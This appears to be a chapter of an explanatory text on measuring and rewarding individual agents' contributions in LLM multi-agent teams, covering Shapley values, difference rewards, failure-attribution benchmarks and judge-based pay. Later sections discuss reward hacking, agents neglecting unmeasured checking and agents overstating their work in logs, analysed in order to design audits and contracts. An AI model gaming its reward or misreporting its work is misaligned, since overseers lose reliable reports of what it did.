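An owner who wants its agent's share to reflect the agent's contribution needs a way to calculate that contribution. The joint result alone is not enough, because the value of an agent's work usually depends on which other agents are working. The usual solution is to compare the whole team's result with the results of smaller teams.

As before, *f*(*S*) is the expected joint reward when team *S* works, and *N* is the whole team of *n* agents. Three rules for crediting agent *i* are common.

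- **Equal division** gives the agent f(N)/n.
- **Marginal contribution** gives it f(N) − f(N without i). Researchers in multi-agent learning call this amount the *difference reward*.
- **The Shapley value** gives it

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every team *S* that does not include *i*, and |S| is the number of agents in *S*. If the agents joined in a random order, the fraction in front would be the probability that exactly the agents in *S* joined before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the agent's marginal contribution averaged over all orders of joining.

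In the fault search, the agent that joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds 0.3. Each agent joins first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4, and together they receive the whole expected reward of 0.8. Rewarding each agent by its marginal contribution would give each only 0.3 and leave 0.2 unassigned, because each agent would have made up for part of the other's absence.

| Task for two agents | One agent alone | Both | Equal division | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
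|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping fault search | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 each | 0.3 each | 0.4 each |
| Task that needs both agents | 0 | 1 | 0.5 each | 1 each | 0.5 each |
| Task that either can do alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |

If a task needs both agents, removing either one destroys the whole result, so each agent's marginal contribution equals the full reward and the total is twice the reward. If either agent can do the task alone, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero even though the task was done.

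Equal division matches the Shapley value in the table only because the two agents are interchangeable. Suppose the web shop passes its tests with probability 0.9 when all three agents work, 0.6 without the fault-finder, and 0 if either the server code or the pages are missing.

| Rule | Server-writer | Page-writer | Fault-finder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
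| Marginal contribution | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The fault-finder adds 0.3 only when it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders. An operator could also scale the marginal contributions down to add up to 0.9, which would give about 0.39, 0.39 and 0.13. That shortcut works reasonably well here, but it fails if every marginal contribution is zero.

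### The Shapley axioms

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the following four conditions for every possible *f*.

- **Efficiency:** the agents' credits add up to the joint reward.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that would add the same amount to any team get the same credit.
- **Dummy:** an agent that adds nothing to any team gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the joint reward is the sum of two scores, an agent's credit is the sum of its credits for each score.

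Equal division violates the dummy condition, since it pays an agent that does nothing. Marginal contribution violates efficiency.

To see why only one rule is left, split *f* into terms c_T, each of which counts only if every member of the team *T* works. In the fault search, each agent has a term of 0.5 of its own, and the pair has a term of 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.2 for the overlap. Agents outside *T* are dummies for the term c_T, so they get none of it. The members of *T* are symmetric, so by efficiency each gets c_T/|T|. Additivity then gives

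φ_i = Σ c_T / |T|

where the sum runs over the teams *T* that include *i*. For each searcher this is 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4, as before.

These conditions make the Shapley value an attractive way to divide a result, but none of them accounts for the resources each agent uses. If one searcher used twice as many tokens as the other for the same chance of success, they would still receive equal credit.

### Dividing a result and rewarding work

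People use the Shapley value both to set fixed shares in advance and to divide a result according to who actually worked. These uses affect incentives differently. In the fault search, suppose that working lowers each agent's payoff by 0.18, as before, and that the other agent works.

| Use of the Shapley value | The agent works | The agent idles |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed half of the reward | 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22 | 0.25 |
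| Recomputed from who worked | 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22 | 0 |

Both agents have the same Shapley value, so a contract based on it would set each agent's share at half the reward. This is the equal split that already failed to get both agents to work.

If the operator recomputes the values after the job, an idle agent is a dummy and gets nothing, while an agent that searched alone gets the whole reward. Each agent then does better by working, whatever the other does. But the rule avoids Holmström's theorem only because the operator has a record of who worked. With that record, the operator could simply pay 0.2 for each search.

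The recomputed rule can also lead agents to do too much work. If a second search costs 0.35, it isn't worthwhile, because it adds only 0.3. An agent would still gain 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 by running it, because 0.1 of its credit would come from its partner, whose credit falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Marginal contribution avoids this flaw because the second searcher receives exactly what the second search adds. Giving both agents zero for the task that either can do alone also makes sense as an incentive, because one of them should stop working.

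The operator can pay marginal contributions without observing effort. It only needs to know that each agent's partner would succeed half the time alone. Each agent then receives the whole reward minus 0.5, so it gains 0.5 if the search succeeds and pays 0.5 if it fails. It expects 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 from working and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from idling. This is the same as the earlier arrangement, in which each agent pays an outsider a fixed fee in exchange for the whole output, except that the outsider now keeps 0.2 on average instead of breaking even.

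### Counterfactual baselines in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a training program can use difference rewards without charging a fee. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) traces them to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. To calculate an agent's difference reward, the program takes the joint reward and subtracts what the team would have earned if the agent had been absent or had taken some fixed action. The agent's own choice does not affect the subtracted amount, so any choice that raises its difference reward raises the joint reward equally. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that other agents cause, which makes it easier for the agent to learn from its own actions. CREDIT, which replays a case with and without a check, applies the same comparison to a single decision.

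The difficulty is finding out what the team would have earned. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues avoided extra runs with a method called COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. They trained a critic, a network that sees every agent's action and estimates the team's future reward, Q(s, a). Agent *i* learns from

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(b) × Q(s, a with i's action replaced by b)

where the sum runs over every action *b* open to the agent, and π_i(b) is the probability that its current policy chooses *b*. The second term is the *counterfactual baseline*. It holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages over what this agent might have done.

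Suppose a searcher works 60% of the time and idles the rest, and its partner is working. If the critic estimates a value of 0.8 when both work and 0.5 when the searcher idles, the baseline is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Working therefore scores 0.8 − 0.68 = 0.12 and idling scores 0.5 − 0.68 = −0.18, so training makes the searcher work more often.

Averaging over an agent's possible actions is practical when the agent chooses among a few moves in a game. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language-model agent's actions are long texts that rarely recur. No program can average over all the messages an agent might have written, and a critic seldom sees the same message twice. Methods for language models therefore usually rerun the team without the agent or ask a model to judge the agent's contribution.

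### What "without this agent" means

An operator can measure an agent's contribution by running the team without it, but first has to decide what replaces the agent. That decision can change the measured contribution more than the choice between marginal contribution and the Shapley value.

| What replaces the server-writer | Chance of success | Server-writer's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
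| Nothing | 0 | 0.90 |
| A default, such as a standard server template | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A smaller, cheaper model | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Deleting the agent measures how much the team depends on its role, but it can also break the software for irrelevant reasons, for instance if the next agent needs a file and receives nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest substituting a default that does no work but still returns output in the right format, such as a database agent that always returns an empty table. Replacing the agent with a weaker model of the same type measures what the stronger model adds, which is more useful to an operator deciding whether to pay for it.

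Yang and colleagues warn that a very weak replacement overstates the value of specialists, while a very strong one can hide a real contribution. Each owner will prefer the replacement that makes its own agent look best, so a rule that bases rewards on contributions should specify the replacements before work begins.

The operator must also decide whether the other agents may react to an agent's absence. Yang and colleagues would replay the recorded run up to the missing agent's first turn and let the rest of the team continue from there. If the page-writer then notices that the server code is missing and writes it, the server-writer's credit falls. Keeping the other agents' messages fixed prevents this, but the comparison is then with a team that carries on as if nobody were missing.

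### How many runs the calculation takes

Calculating exact Shapley values for *n* agents requires the result of every possible team, of which there are 2ⁿ, including the empty one. Calculating each agent's marginal contribution to the full team requires only the results of the full team and the *n* teams that lack one agent. Estimating Shapley values from random orders in which agents join the team takes about *n* runs per order.

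| Agents | Marginal contributions | Exact Shapley values | 200 random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 600 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 4,000 |

Yang and colleagues write that a few hundred samples are enough to rank agents reliably. For a team of ten, though, sampling 200 orders would take more runs than the exact calculation unless the operator reused results for repeated teams. Without such reuse, sampling starts to take fewer runs at about a dozen agents. If each marginal contribution lies between 0 and 1, the average over 200 orders has a standard error of at most 0.035.

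These counts assume that one run is enough to measure a team's expected reward, but estimating a chance of success takes dozens of runs. At $2 a run, testing all eight web shop teams 50 times each would cost up to $800. An operator might reasonably spend that once to set shares for a hundred similar shops, but not to divide the fee for one.

### Training with one agent masked

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a method for training a planner that splits a question into subtasks and workers that carry them out with search and code tools. One language model plays all the roles under different prompts. After each attempt, SHARP hides one worker's output, lets the system answer again and calculates

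worker's credit = success of the original attempt − success without the worker's output

Success is 0 or 1, so a worker's credit is 1 if it turned failure into success, −1 if it turned success into failure and 0 if it made no difference. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. An agent's total reward is 0.9 times the team's success plus 0.9 times its own credit, with up to 0.1 more for valid tool calls. A worker that turned failure into success therefore gets about twice the reward of one that made no difference to a successful attempt.

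SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value, but its formula compares the full team only with teams that lack one worker. This makes it a difference reward, so it gives no credit to either of two workers who both find the same essential fact.

The developers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking several facts. They then tested it on new MuSiQue questions and on three other search and reasoning benchmarks.

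| System, all with Qwen3-8B | MuSiQue | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, no training | 38.2 | 26.3 |
| Single agent, reinforcement learning | 45.9 | 27.9 |
| MATPO: planner and workers trained on team success | 47.0 | 30.8 |
| SHARP | 50.8 | 32.6 |

The paper reports an average gain of 14% for SHARP over multi-agent systems. That is a relative gain over the mean of four systems, one of which had no training. SHARP beat MATPO, the best of the four, by 1.75 points, or about 6%. The MuSiQue test had 200 questions, so a lead of 3.8 points there is seven or eight questions.

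Giving individual credit only to the planner raised the MuSiQue score from 47.0 to 47.6, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.0. The full method raised the score by more than those two gains combined. The trained system also used about 9% fewer tokens per question, but the time per training batch nearly doubled, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, and an operator could have used that extra time for more training.

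After training, 13.0% of worker calls received positive credit and 4.4% received negative credit, so more than four fifths made no difference to the score. Some of those may have been useless, but others may have produced facts that the planner or another worker could also supply.

A worker's credit also depends on the answer key. One question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the system answered accordingly. When the worker's output was hidden, the system answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper lists this worker as an example of a harmful worker.

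### From agents to messages

SHARP's credit covers everything a worker does in an attempt. Yang and colleagues propose dividing an agent's Shapley value further among its messages, so that training can reinforce the useful ones. A judge, which may be another language model, labels each message 1 if it furthers the agent's overall contribution, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against it. A message with label *s*, from an agent that wrote *k* messages, then receives

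φ_i × (1/k + λ(s − average label))

where λ sets how much the labels matter. Suppose an agent with a Shapley value of 0.4 writes four messages with labels 1, 0, 0 and −1. With λ = 0.25, the messages receive 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The amounts always add up to the agent's credit, so a mistaken label can shift credit between that agent's messages but not from one agent to another.

Yang and colleagues treat failures separately, because the credits for a failed run add up to zero and give little guidance. They look for the first message that sent the work off course and train the model to prefer a better alternative at that point. Later messages that try to repair the damage can still earn approval. To find the error, a judge examines the run up to its midpoint, then searches the earlier or later half the same way, which takes about log₂ *T* checks for *T* messages. The search is reliable only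 if a run stays off course after the first error. If an agent repairs one error and another follows, the search may stop at the later one.

The paper contains no experiments. It claims that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit. This is true if credit is measured by marginal contribution, but a Shapley value gives each of two interchangeable agents half the credit. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent's marginal contribution is zero, but its Shapley value is 14/3.

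### Letting the agents work it out

In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the agents work out the contributions themselves. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan helps or harms the others, then asks for a payment if it helps or offers one if it harms. After the task, the agents estimate their contributions and negotiate over the reward.

In the simplest test, one agent must pull a lever and lose 1 so that another can leave a room and gain 10. Their joint gain is 9, and neither can achieve it alone, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. The agent that leaves should therefore give the other 5.5. Agents built on DeepSeek-V3 usually failed to cooperate when they could only negotiate, but agents that used the full procedure cooperated and agreed on nearly equal gains.

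However, the formula that Hua and colleagues give the agents for their estimates is not the Shapley value, because it uses the agent's marginal contribution to the full team in every term of the sum. The weights add up to 1, so the result equals that marginal contribution. In the lever game, the formula would award each agent 9. Together these awards would be twice the total available, and the agents would have to settle the difference by bargaining.

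A larger test used a game in which four heroes fight a monster. Attacking earned a hero 2 points, while healing others or drawing the monster's attacks earned only 0.5, although the team needed all three. Hua and colleagues compared the negotiated shares of the reward with "expected" shares at three levels of difficulty. The average error was 1.0 percentage point with the full procedure and 2.4 percentage points with only the reasoning before each action. An equal split would have done better than the latter, with an error of 2.0 percentage points.

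The published figures for the expected shares match a simple tally of each hero's damage dealt, health restored and damage absorbed, with every point counted equally. Such a tally equals the Shapley value only if the team's reward is the sum of those points. In this game the reward depended on how many heroes survived and how quickly they won, so the expected shares are not Shapley values. The experiment therefore shows that the agents can agree on shares close to a sensible count of visible work, but it is much weaker evidence that they can estimate what the team would have achieved without a given member.

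Hua and colleagues also tested six agents with the roles of a software company, such as programmer and chief technology officer, on two small programs. They compared each agent's share of the reward with a range calculated from lines of code, decisions, documents and fixes. Seven of the 12 shares fell within their range. The largest miss was for a chief technology officer, which received 25% when its range was 5–12%. In the negotiations, the programmer argued, "Without me, no app exists." That was true, but the program also needed several other roles, so marginal contributions cannot settle such a dispute.

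### Reading contributions from a single run

SLIC, an algorithm by Jiang and colleagues, traces how statements in a finished run led to the result, so it needs neither reruns nor negotiation. It works in four steps.

1. It lists the scored items that the final output satisfies, such as a correct diagnosis.
2. A language model traces each item back through the earlier statements that support it and notes which agent made each step.
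3. For each item, the algorithm finds the smallest sets of agents whose steps are enough to produce it. It discards any set that contains a smaller sufficient set.
4. It treats an item as achieved by any team that includes one of these sets, and calculates Shapley values from that.

In a medical example, a correct diagnosis is worth 10 points and a correct prescription 20. Agents A and B reach the diagnosis together, and C reaches it alone. The prescription needs A, B and D.

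| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 10 |
| Prescription | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 | 20 |
| Semantic Shapley value | 8.33 | 8.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 30 |
| Marginal contribution | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

C gets most of the credit for the diagnosis because it can reach it alone, whereas A and B need each other. But C's marginal contribution is zero, since A and B would have reached the diagnosis without it.

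Jiang and colleagues tested SLIC on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents working independently on separate parts. They scored every combination of the agents' answers to get exact Shapley values, then compared these with the results of methods that need less computation. A rank correlation of 1 means that a method ranks the agents in the same order as the exact values.

| Method | Rank correlation | Total error in points | Model calls per question |
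|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| SLIC | 0.81 | 6.6 | 13.7 |
| Marginal contributions | 0.58 | 15.1 | 54.8 |
| A language model's overall judgment | 0.48 | 12.9 | 13.7 |

SLIC used 86% fewer calls than the exact calculation with three agents and 93% fewer with four. With four agents, its rank correlation fell to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the overall judgment, which used the same number of calls. SLIC's lead over that method was smaller than with three agents. In one three-agent case, two agents had identified a tropical disease, but the analysis mistakenly credited only the one that called it a possibility, because the scoring item required a possible diagnosis and the other agent had stated it as certain.

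The test suited the method well because the agents did not react to one another, so removing one agent's answer left the others' unchanged, and because Jiang and colleagues excluded scoring items on which repeated judgments disagreed. They have no exact values to compare with for teams whose agents do respond to one another, so they damaged each agent's output in 200 runs of four other workflows and recorded how far the score fell. The ranking of agents by semantic Shapley value had an average correlation of 0.87 with the ranking by score loss when the damage was moderate or severe, and 0.61 when it was slight. Some agents contributed little but could still ruin the result if they made an error, so an agent that receives little credit may still need close supervision.

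The researchers also checked 160 of the links the language model had traced. When they removed the supporting statements and let the agent answer again, the statement that depended on them appeared in 2% of attempts, compared with 96% before. This suggests the links SLIC finds are mostly real, though the test can't show how many SLIC misses. Replacing the model that traces the links changed many individual links but left the ranking of agents fairly similar, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. The sizes of the credits varied more, which matters if they determine payments.

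A single run also cannot show what the team would have done without one of its agents. In the medical example, D might have worked out the right dose itself if A and B had said nothing. SLIC would still divide the credit for the prescription equally among the three, because it measures how they produced this result, not how replaceable each one was. That seems reasonable for dividing a fee after the job. But an operator deciding which agents to hire next needs to know how replaceable each one is, and finding out still requires running the team without that agent.

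## Paying on contribution when it is measured badly

Measuring each agent's contribution by rerunning the team without it takes a lot of compute, so an operator may prefer to have a person or a language model read the logs and judge which agents worked. This judge will sometimes be wrong. Paying agents based on its judgments makes sense only if that costs less than paying them based on the team's success, which needs no judge.

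In the fault search, let working cost an agent 0.09, and suppose the principal wants both agents to search. The agents are indifferent to risk and have limited liability. If the principal pays on success, each agent needs a share of 0.30 and receives it in 80% of jobs, so the expected payment is 0.24. Now suppose a judge says correctly with probability *q* whether an agent worked, and the principal pays a bonus *b* whenever the judge says it did. An agent that works expects qb − c, and one that idles expects (1 − q)b. Working is at least as good if

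b ≥ c / (2q − 1)

| Judge's accuracy *q* | Bonus needed | Expected payment to a worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.615 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | No bonus is large enough | – |

The judge is therefore cheaper only if it is right more than about 61.5% of the time and costs little to run. If finding the fault is worth $100, a judge that is right 80% of the time saves $12 per agent, but carefully reading a long log could cost more than that. The principal owes the bonus even when the search fails, so the money cannot come out of that job's reward.

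### Strict and lenient judges

A judge may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If β is the chance that it credits an agent that worked and α is the chance that it credits an agent that idled, the bonus needed is c/(β − α). *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula of this form for an agent with limited liability that chooses how hard to control a physical system, although that agent dislikes risk. For an agent indifferent to risk, the expected payment is c/(1 − α/β), so for a given c it depends only on the ratio α/β.

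| Judge | Credits a worker | Credits an idler | Bonus needed | Expected payment to a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Even-handed | 75% | 25% | 0.18 | 0.135 |
| Lenient | 100% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

All three judges are right 75% of the time when half the agents they judge have worked, but the principal pays agents twice as much under the lenient judge as under the strict one. The principal pays the same under the strict judge as under a perfect one, because an idle agent is never paid. An owner who dislikes risk would want higher pay under the strict judge, since half of its agent's honest work earns nothing.

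### When to use both signals

The principal can also pay on both success and the judge's verdict. Holmström showed in 1979 that a contract should use an additional signal if and only if that signal provides information about the agent's action that the contract's existing signals do not. Economists call this the *informativeness principle*.

Used on its own, the judge with an accuracy of 0.6 is a worse basis for pay than success. Suppose its mistakes are unrelated to whether the search succeeds, and that the other agent works.

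| The principal pays if | Chance if the agent works | Chance if it idles | Ratio | Expected payment to a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team succeeds | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| The judge says the agent worked | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.15 |

Requiring both cuts the payment from 0.24 to 0.15, so even a poor judge can be worth having. The payment returns to 0.24 if the judge looks at the test result and credits everyone whenever the team succeeds, because its verdict then adds nothing to what the principal already knew.

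The ratio column also shows why the threshold is 61.5%, the accuracy at which q/(1 − q) equals 1.6. The same comparison applies to long records. Jeong and colleagues prove that a principal choosing between two payments after a series of noisy measurements should make the larger one when the whole series is sufficiently more likely under high effort than under low effort.

A signal can be useful even if the agent has no effect on it. For example, a contract can include a complexity score for the code, which no searcher controls, because a failed search is weaker evidence of idleness when the code is complex.

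### Work that the measure misses

Tests and judges usually detect some kinds of work better than others. In 1991, Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how an agent divides its effort among several tasks when the principal can measure only some of them. A strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest, so the best contract may reward measured work weakly or not at all.

Suppose the page-writer has 10,000 tokens to divide between writing pages, which the company can count, and checking them, which it cannot. The shop's value in dollars is four times the thousands of tokens spent on writing multiplied by the thousands spent on checking. An equal split maximises this value, and the agent has instructions to use one. Its training favours following instructions, so it treats moving *d* thousand tokens away from that split as a loss of d²/2 dollars. If the company pays *p* dollars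 for each thousand tokens' worth of finished pages, the agent gains pd − d²/2 by moving *d* thousand tokens into writing. This gain is greatest when d = p, so the agent moves *p* thousand tokens.

| Bonus *p* | Tokens for writing | Tokens for checking | Value of the shop | Value minus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | $100 | $100 |
| $1 | 6,000 | 4,000 | $96 | $90 |
| $2 | 7,000 | 3,000 | $84 | $70 |
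| $4 | 9,000 | 1,000 | $36 | $0 |

At a bonus of $4, the company counts 80% more pages, but its shop is worth 64% less. The example is unfavorable to bonuses because the agent spends all its tokens anyway, so a bonus can only redirect its effort. If the agent would otherwise leave half its tokens unused, a small bonus might be worth the distortion.

How a reward for one task affects effort on another depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes two tasks as substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and as complements if it makes further effort on the other easier. A fixed token budget makes writing and checking substitutes. But an agent that has just read the server code closely to extend it can check that code with less effort, so a reward for extending it might increase checking too.

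*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the 1991 result to AI systems that exploit their reward functions, and argues that the structure of the performance measure is unusually easy to see in AI. If so, a designer can often list in advance the work that the score doesn't measure. The optimised prompts that raised Malenfant's team scores while nearly eliminating checks fit the same pattern. An operator can measure the neglected work, for example by planting faults, or give it to a separate agent with a flat reward. The second option is close to Holmström and Milgrom's own advice to group tasks by how easily the principal can measure them.

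### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Whether any of this is practical depends on how accurate judges are. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled each log with its decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15–30% of the labels. The best automated method named the right agent in 53.5% of the logs but the right step in only 14.2%.

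Accuracy has since improved. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models by simply prompting them with the logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method built around the older model GPT-4o. EMFA traces how information passed between steps, picks up to four suspect steps and has the model judge whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. The table gives results for the two parts of Who&When, whose logs average about 9 and 29 steps by Zheng and colleagues' count.

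| Method | Shorter logs: agent | Shorter logs: step | Longer logs: agent | Longer logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted directly | 30% | 13% | 46% | 0% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The gap between 74% and 82% means little, because Zheng and colleagues' percentages match a test set of only 28 longer logs, in which each log changes the score by 3.6 percentage points.

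Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the error than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, and it located the failing step in 48% of the shorter logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14%. However, training the classifier requires logs that experts have labelled, and reading activations requires access to the model's weights.

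A judge also needs to see what the agents saw. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the TraceElephant benchmark from 220 failures, recording every agent's inputs as well as its outputs. With the full record, their main method identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%, compared with 54% and 17% with outputs only. Withholding the correct answer to the task lowered the full-record figures to 59% and 26%. Hiding the result from a judge to keep its verdict independent may therefore make the verdict less accurate.

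### What counts as being at fault

Even a perfect judge would need a definition of fault, and the benchmarks use different ones. Suppose the server-writer introduces a bug and the fault-finder, whose job is to catch it, misses it. Under the Who&When definition, the server-writer made the decisive error because its mistake came first. Under TraceElephant's, the fault-finder did, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. Either definition is defensible for debugging, but if money depends on the verdict, the rule has to specify one before the work starts.

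Experts often disagree as well. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts independently marked every step that helped cause a failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. The paper concludes that benchmarks with one correct answer per log make models look worse than they are. When models were scored on how well they ranked steps by the number of experts who would mark them, all of them did much better than chance.

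That is encouraging for debugging, where several plausible causes are more useful than one, but less so for contracts, because an owner who loses money over a verdict could find an expert to dispute it. Disputes over which agent was at fault may be rarer than disputes over which step was. TraceElephant's annotators agreed more about agents (0.72) than about steps (0.64), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

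An accuracy of 67% is not directly comparable with the threshold of 61.5%, because they measure different things. Suppose exactly one of three agents is at fault, and a judge names it two thirds of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. The judge then clears a blameless agent with probability 5/6 and a guilty one with probability 1/3, a ratio of 2.5, which is better than the 1.6 for team success in the fault search. But being at fault is not the same as idling, since a hard-working agent can make the decisive error and an idle one can escape blame because another agent failed first. These benchmarks also contain only failures, so they give no direct evidence about dividing the reward for a success. The closest evidence is the test of SLIC on agents that worked independently.

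### Biased judges

Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers written by the same model. An agent could therefore earn more for reasons unrelated to its work, such as writing a long report, having its log come first, or being built on the same model as the judge. An operator can shuffle the logs, remove the agents' names and limit the length of reports, but a model's style is hard to hide.

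*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) shows that a model checking its own output can approve many wrong answers. It describes a team of four agents that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases, built on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google. One agent ranks the candidate diseases. A второй agent, the verifier, uses the same model to confirm, flag or refute the top candidate, based on evidence compiled by a program. In 1,108 cases, 51% of confirmed diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% of refuted ones. These figures imply that the verifier confirmed about 83% of the correct diagnoses and 44% of the wrong ones.

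A rule that rewarded the first agent for every confirmation would therefore often reward it for a wrong answer. The verdict was still useful, because the model separated right from wrong diagnoses better than fixed rules applied to the same evidence did. Chen did not test a different model as the verifier, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the leniency comes from using the same model to diagnose and verify.

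Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Asking the same judge again reduces random error but doesn't change the judge's preferences. A study by In and colleagues found that different models disagreed with one another more than repeated runs of one model did, and that combining models from different families produced better rankings than sampling one model three times.

### Why running the task again gives noisy answers

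An operator that distrusts judges can measure an agent's contribution by running the task with and without it. In the fault search, the second searcher's true contribution is 0.3. If the operator runs the task once with both searchers and once with only the first, the measured contribution is 1 in 40% of comparisons, 0 in 50% and −1 in 10%.

Real agents vary at least this much. In one office task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this to early decisions, where runs diverge and the effects compound. The variation remains even when scores are averaged over hundreds of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and found that the score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points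 depending on the run. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), reliably detecting an improvement of 2 points on those tasks takes about 9 runs, and 1 point takes about 36.

In Chen's diagnosis system, three of the four agents act after the ranking is final, so their true contribution to its accuracy is zero. When Chen removed them one at a time and reran 624 cases, accuracy fell by 1.8 points without the verifier in one comparison and rose by 2.4 points without the summary-writer in another. A contract based on those runs would have rewarded the verifier and fined the summary-writer for chance differences in the ranking agent's output.

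Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, attributes the noise to the model making every later choice afresh when an operator changes one step and lets the run continue. An early step that had nothing to do with the failure can then seem important, because rerunning from it gives the agent another chance at the decision that caused the failure. Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero doesn't solve this. On shared servers, rounding varies slightly with the number of requests processed together, so the model can still give different answers.

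Shah proposes blaming the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by a statistically significant amount. If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, Shah uses Shapley values to divide the blame between them. The method gave the right answer on small artificial examples with known causes, but Shah does not report tests on a large set of real runs.

In a simulator, the operator can remove much of the noise by using the same random events in both runs. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) examines 256 cases in which agents place fire suppression on a map. With shared random events, the measured credit did not vary in 196 of them, partly because in 76 cases deleting the agent's action changed nothing on the map, so its credit was exactly zero. With separate random events, even those agents would have received credit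 or blame depending on how the fire happened to spread. Shah notes that sharing random events is hard for language-model agents, because the two runs soon contain different text.

More runs cannot correct a comparison that is wrong on average. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) adds noise to repeated runs of coding agents and finds that averaging two replays recovers some of the lost performance, but warns that averaging generally cannot remove a systematic shift. For instance, if the test database is not reset between runs, every repeat may start from a slightly easier job. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) identifies another shift. Deleting an agent changes what all the later agents read, so the comparison includes the value of the agent's presence as well as the value of what it wrote. This extra amount is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it does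 not affect which message looks best. But it differs between points in the run, so it affects an operator's comparison of one agent's credit with another's.

### Claiming credit

Agents may also change their behaviour to raise their measured contribution, most easily by overstating their work. A fault-finder that skimmed the code can write in its log that it reviewed every file, and a judge that reads only the log has no reason to doubt it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an operator who selects prompts or models by the judge's score will tend to keep those that produce flattering logs.

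Random audits are the usual remedy. Suppose an audit always reveals whether an agent worked, and the principal audits a fifth of the jobs. If an agent keeps its bonus unless an audit catches it idling, the bonus must be at least 0.09/0.2 = 0.45. An agent that works collects it on every job, so this costs nearly twice as much as paying on team success. Paying only when an audit confirms the work is far cheaper. The bonus is still 0.45, but the principal pays it on only a fifth of the jobs, so the expected payment is 0.09 per job plus the cost of the audits.

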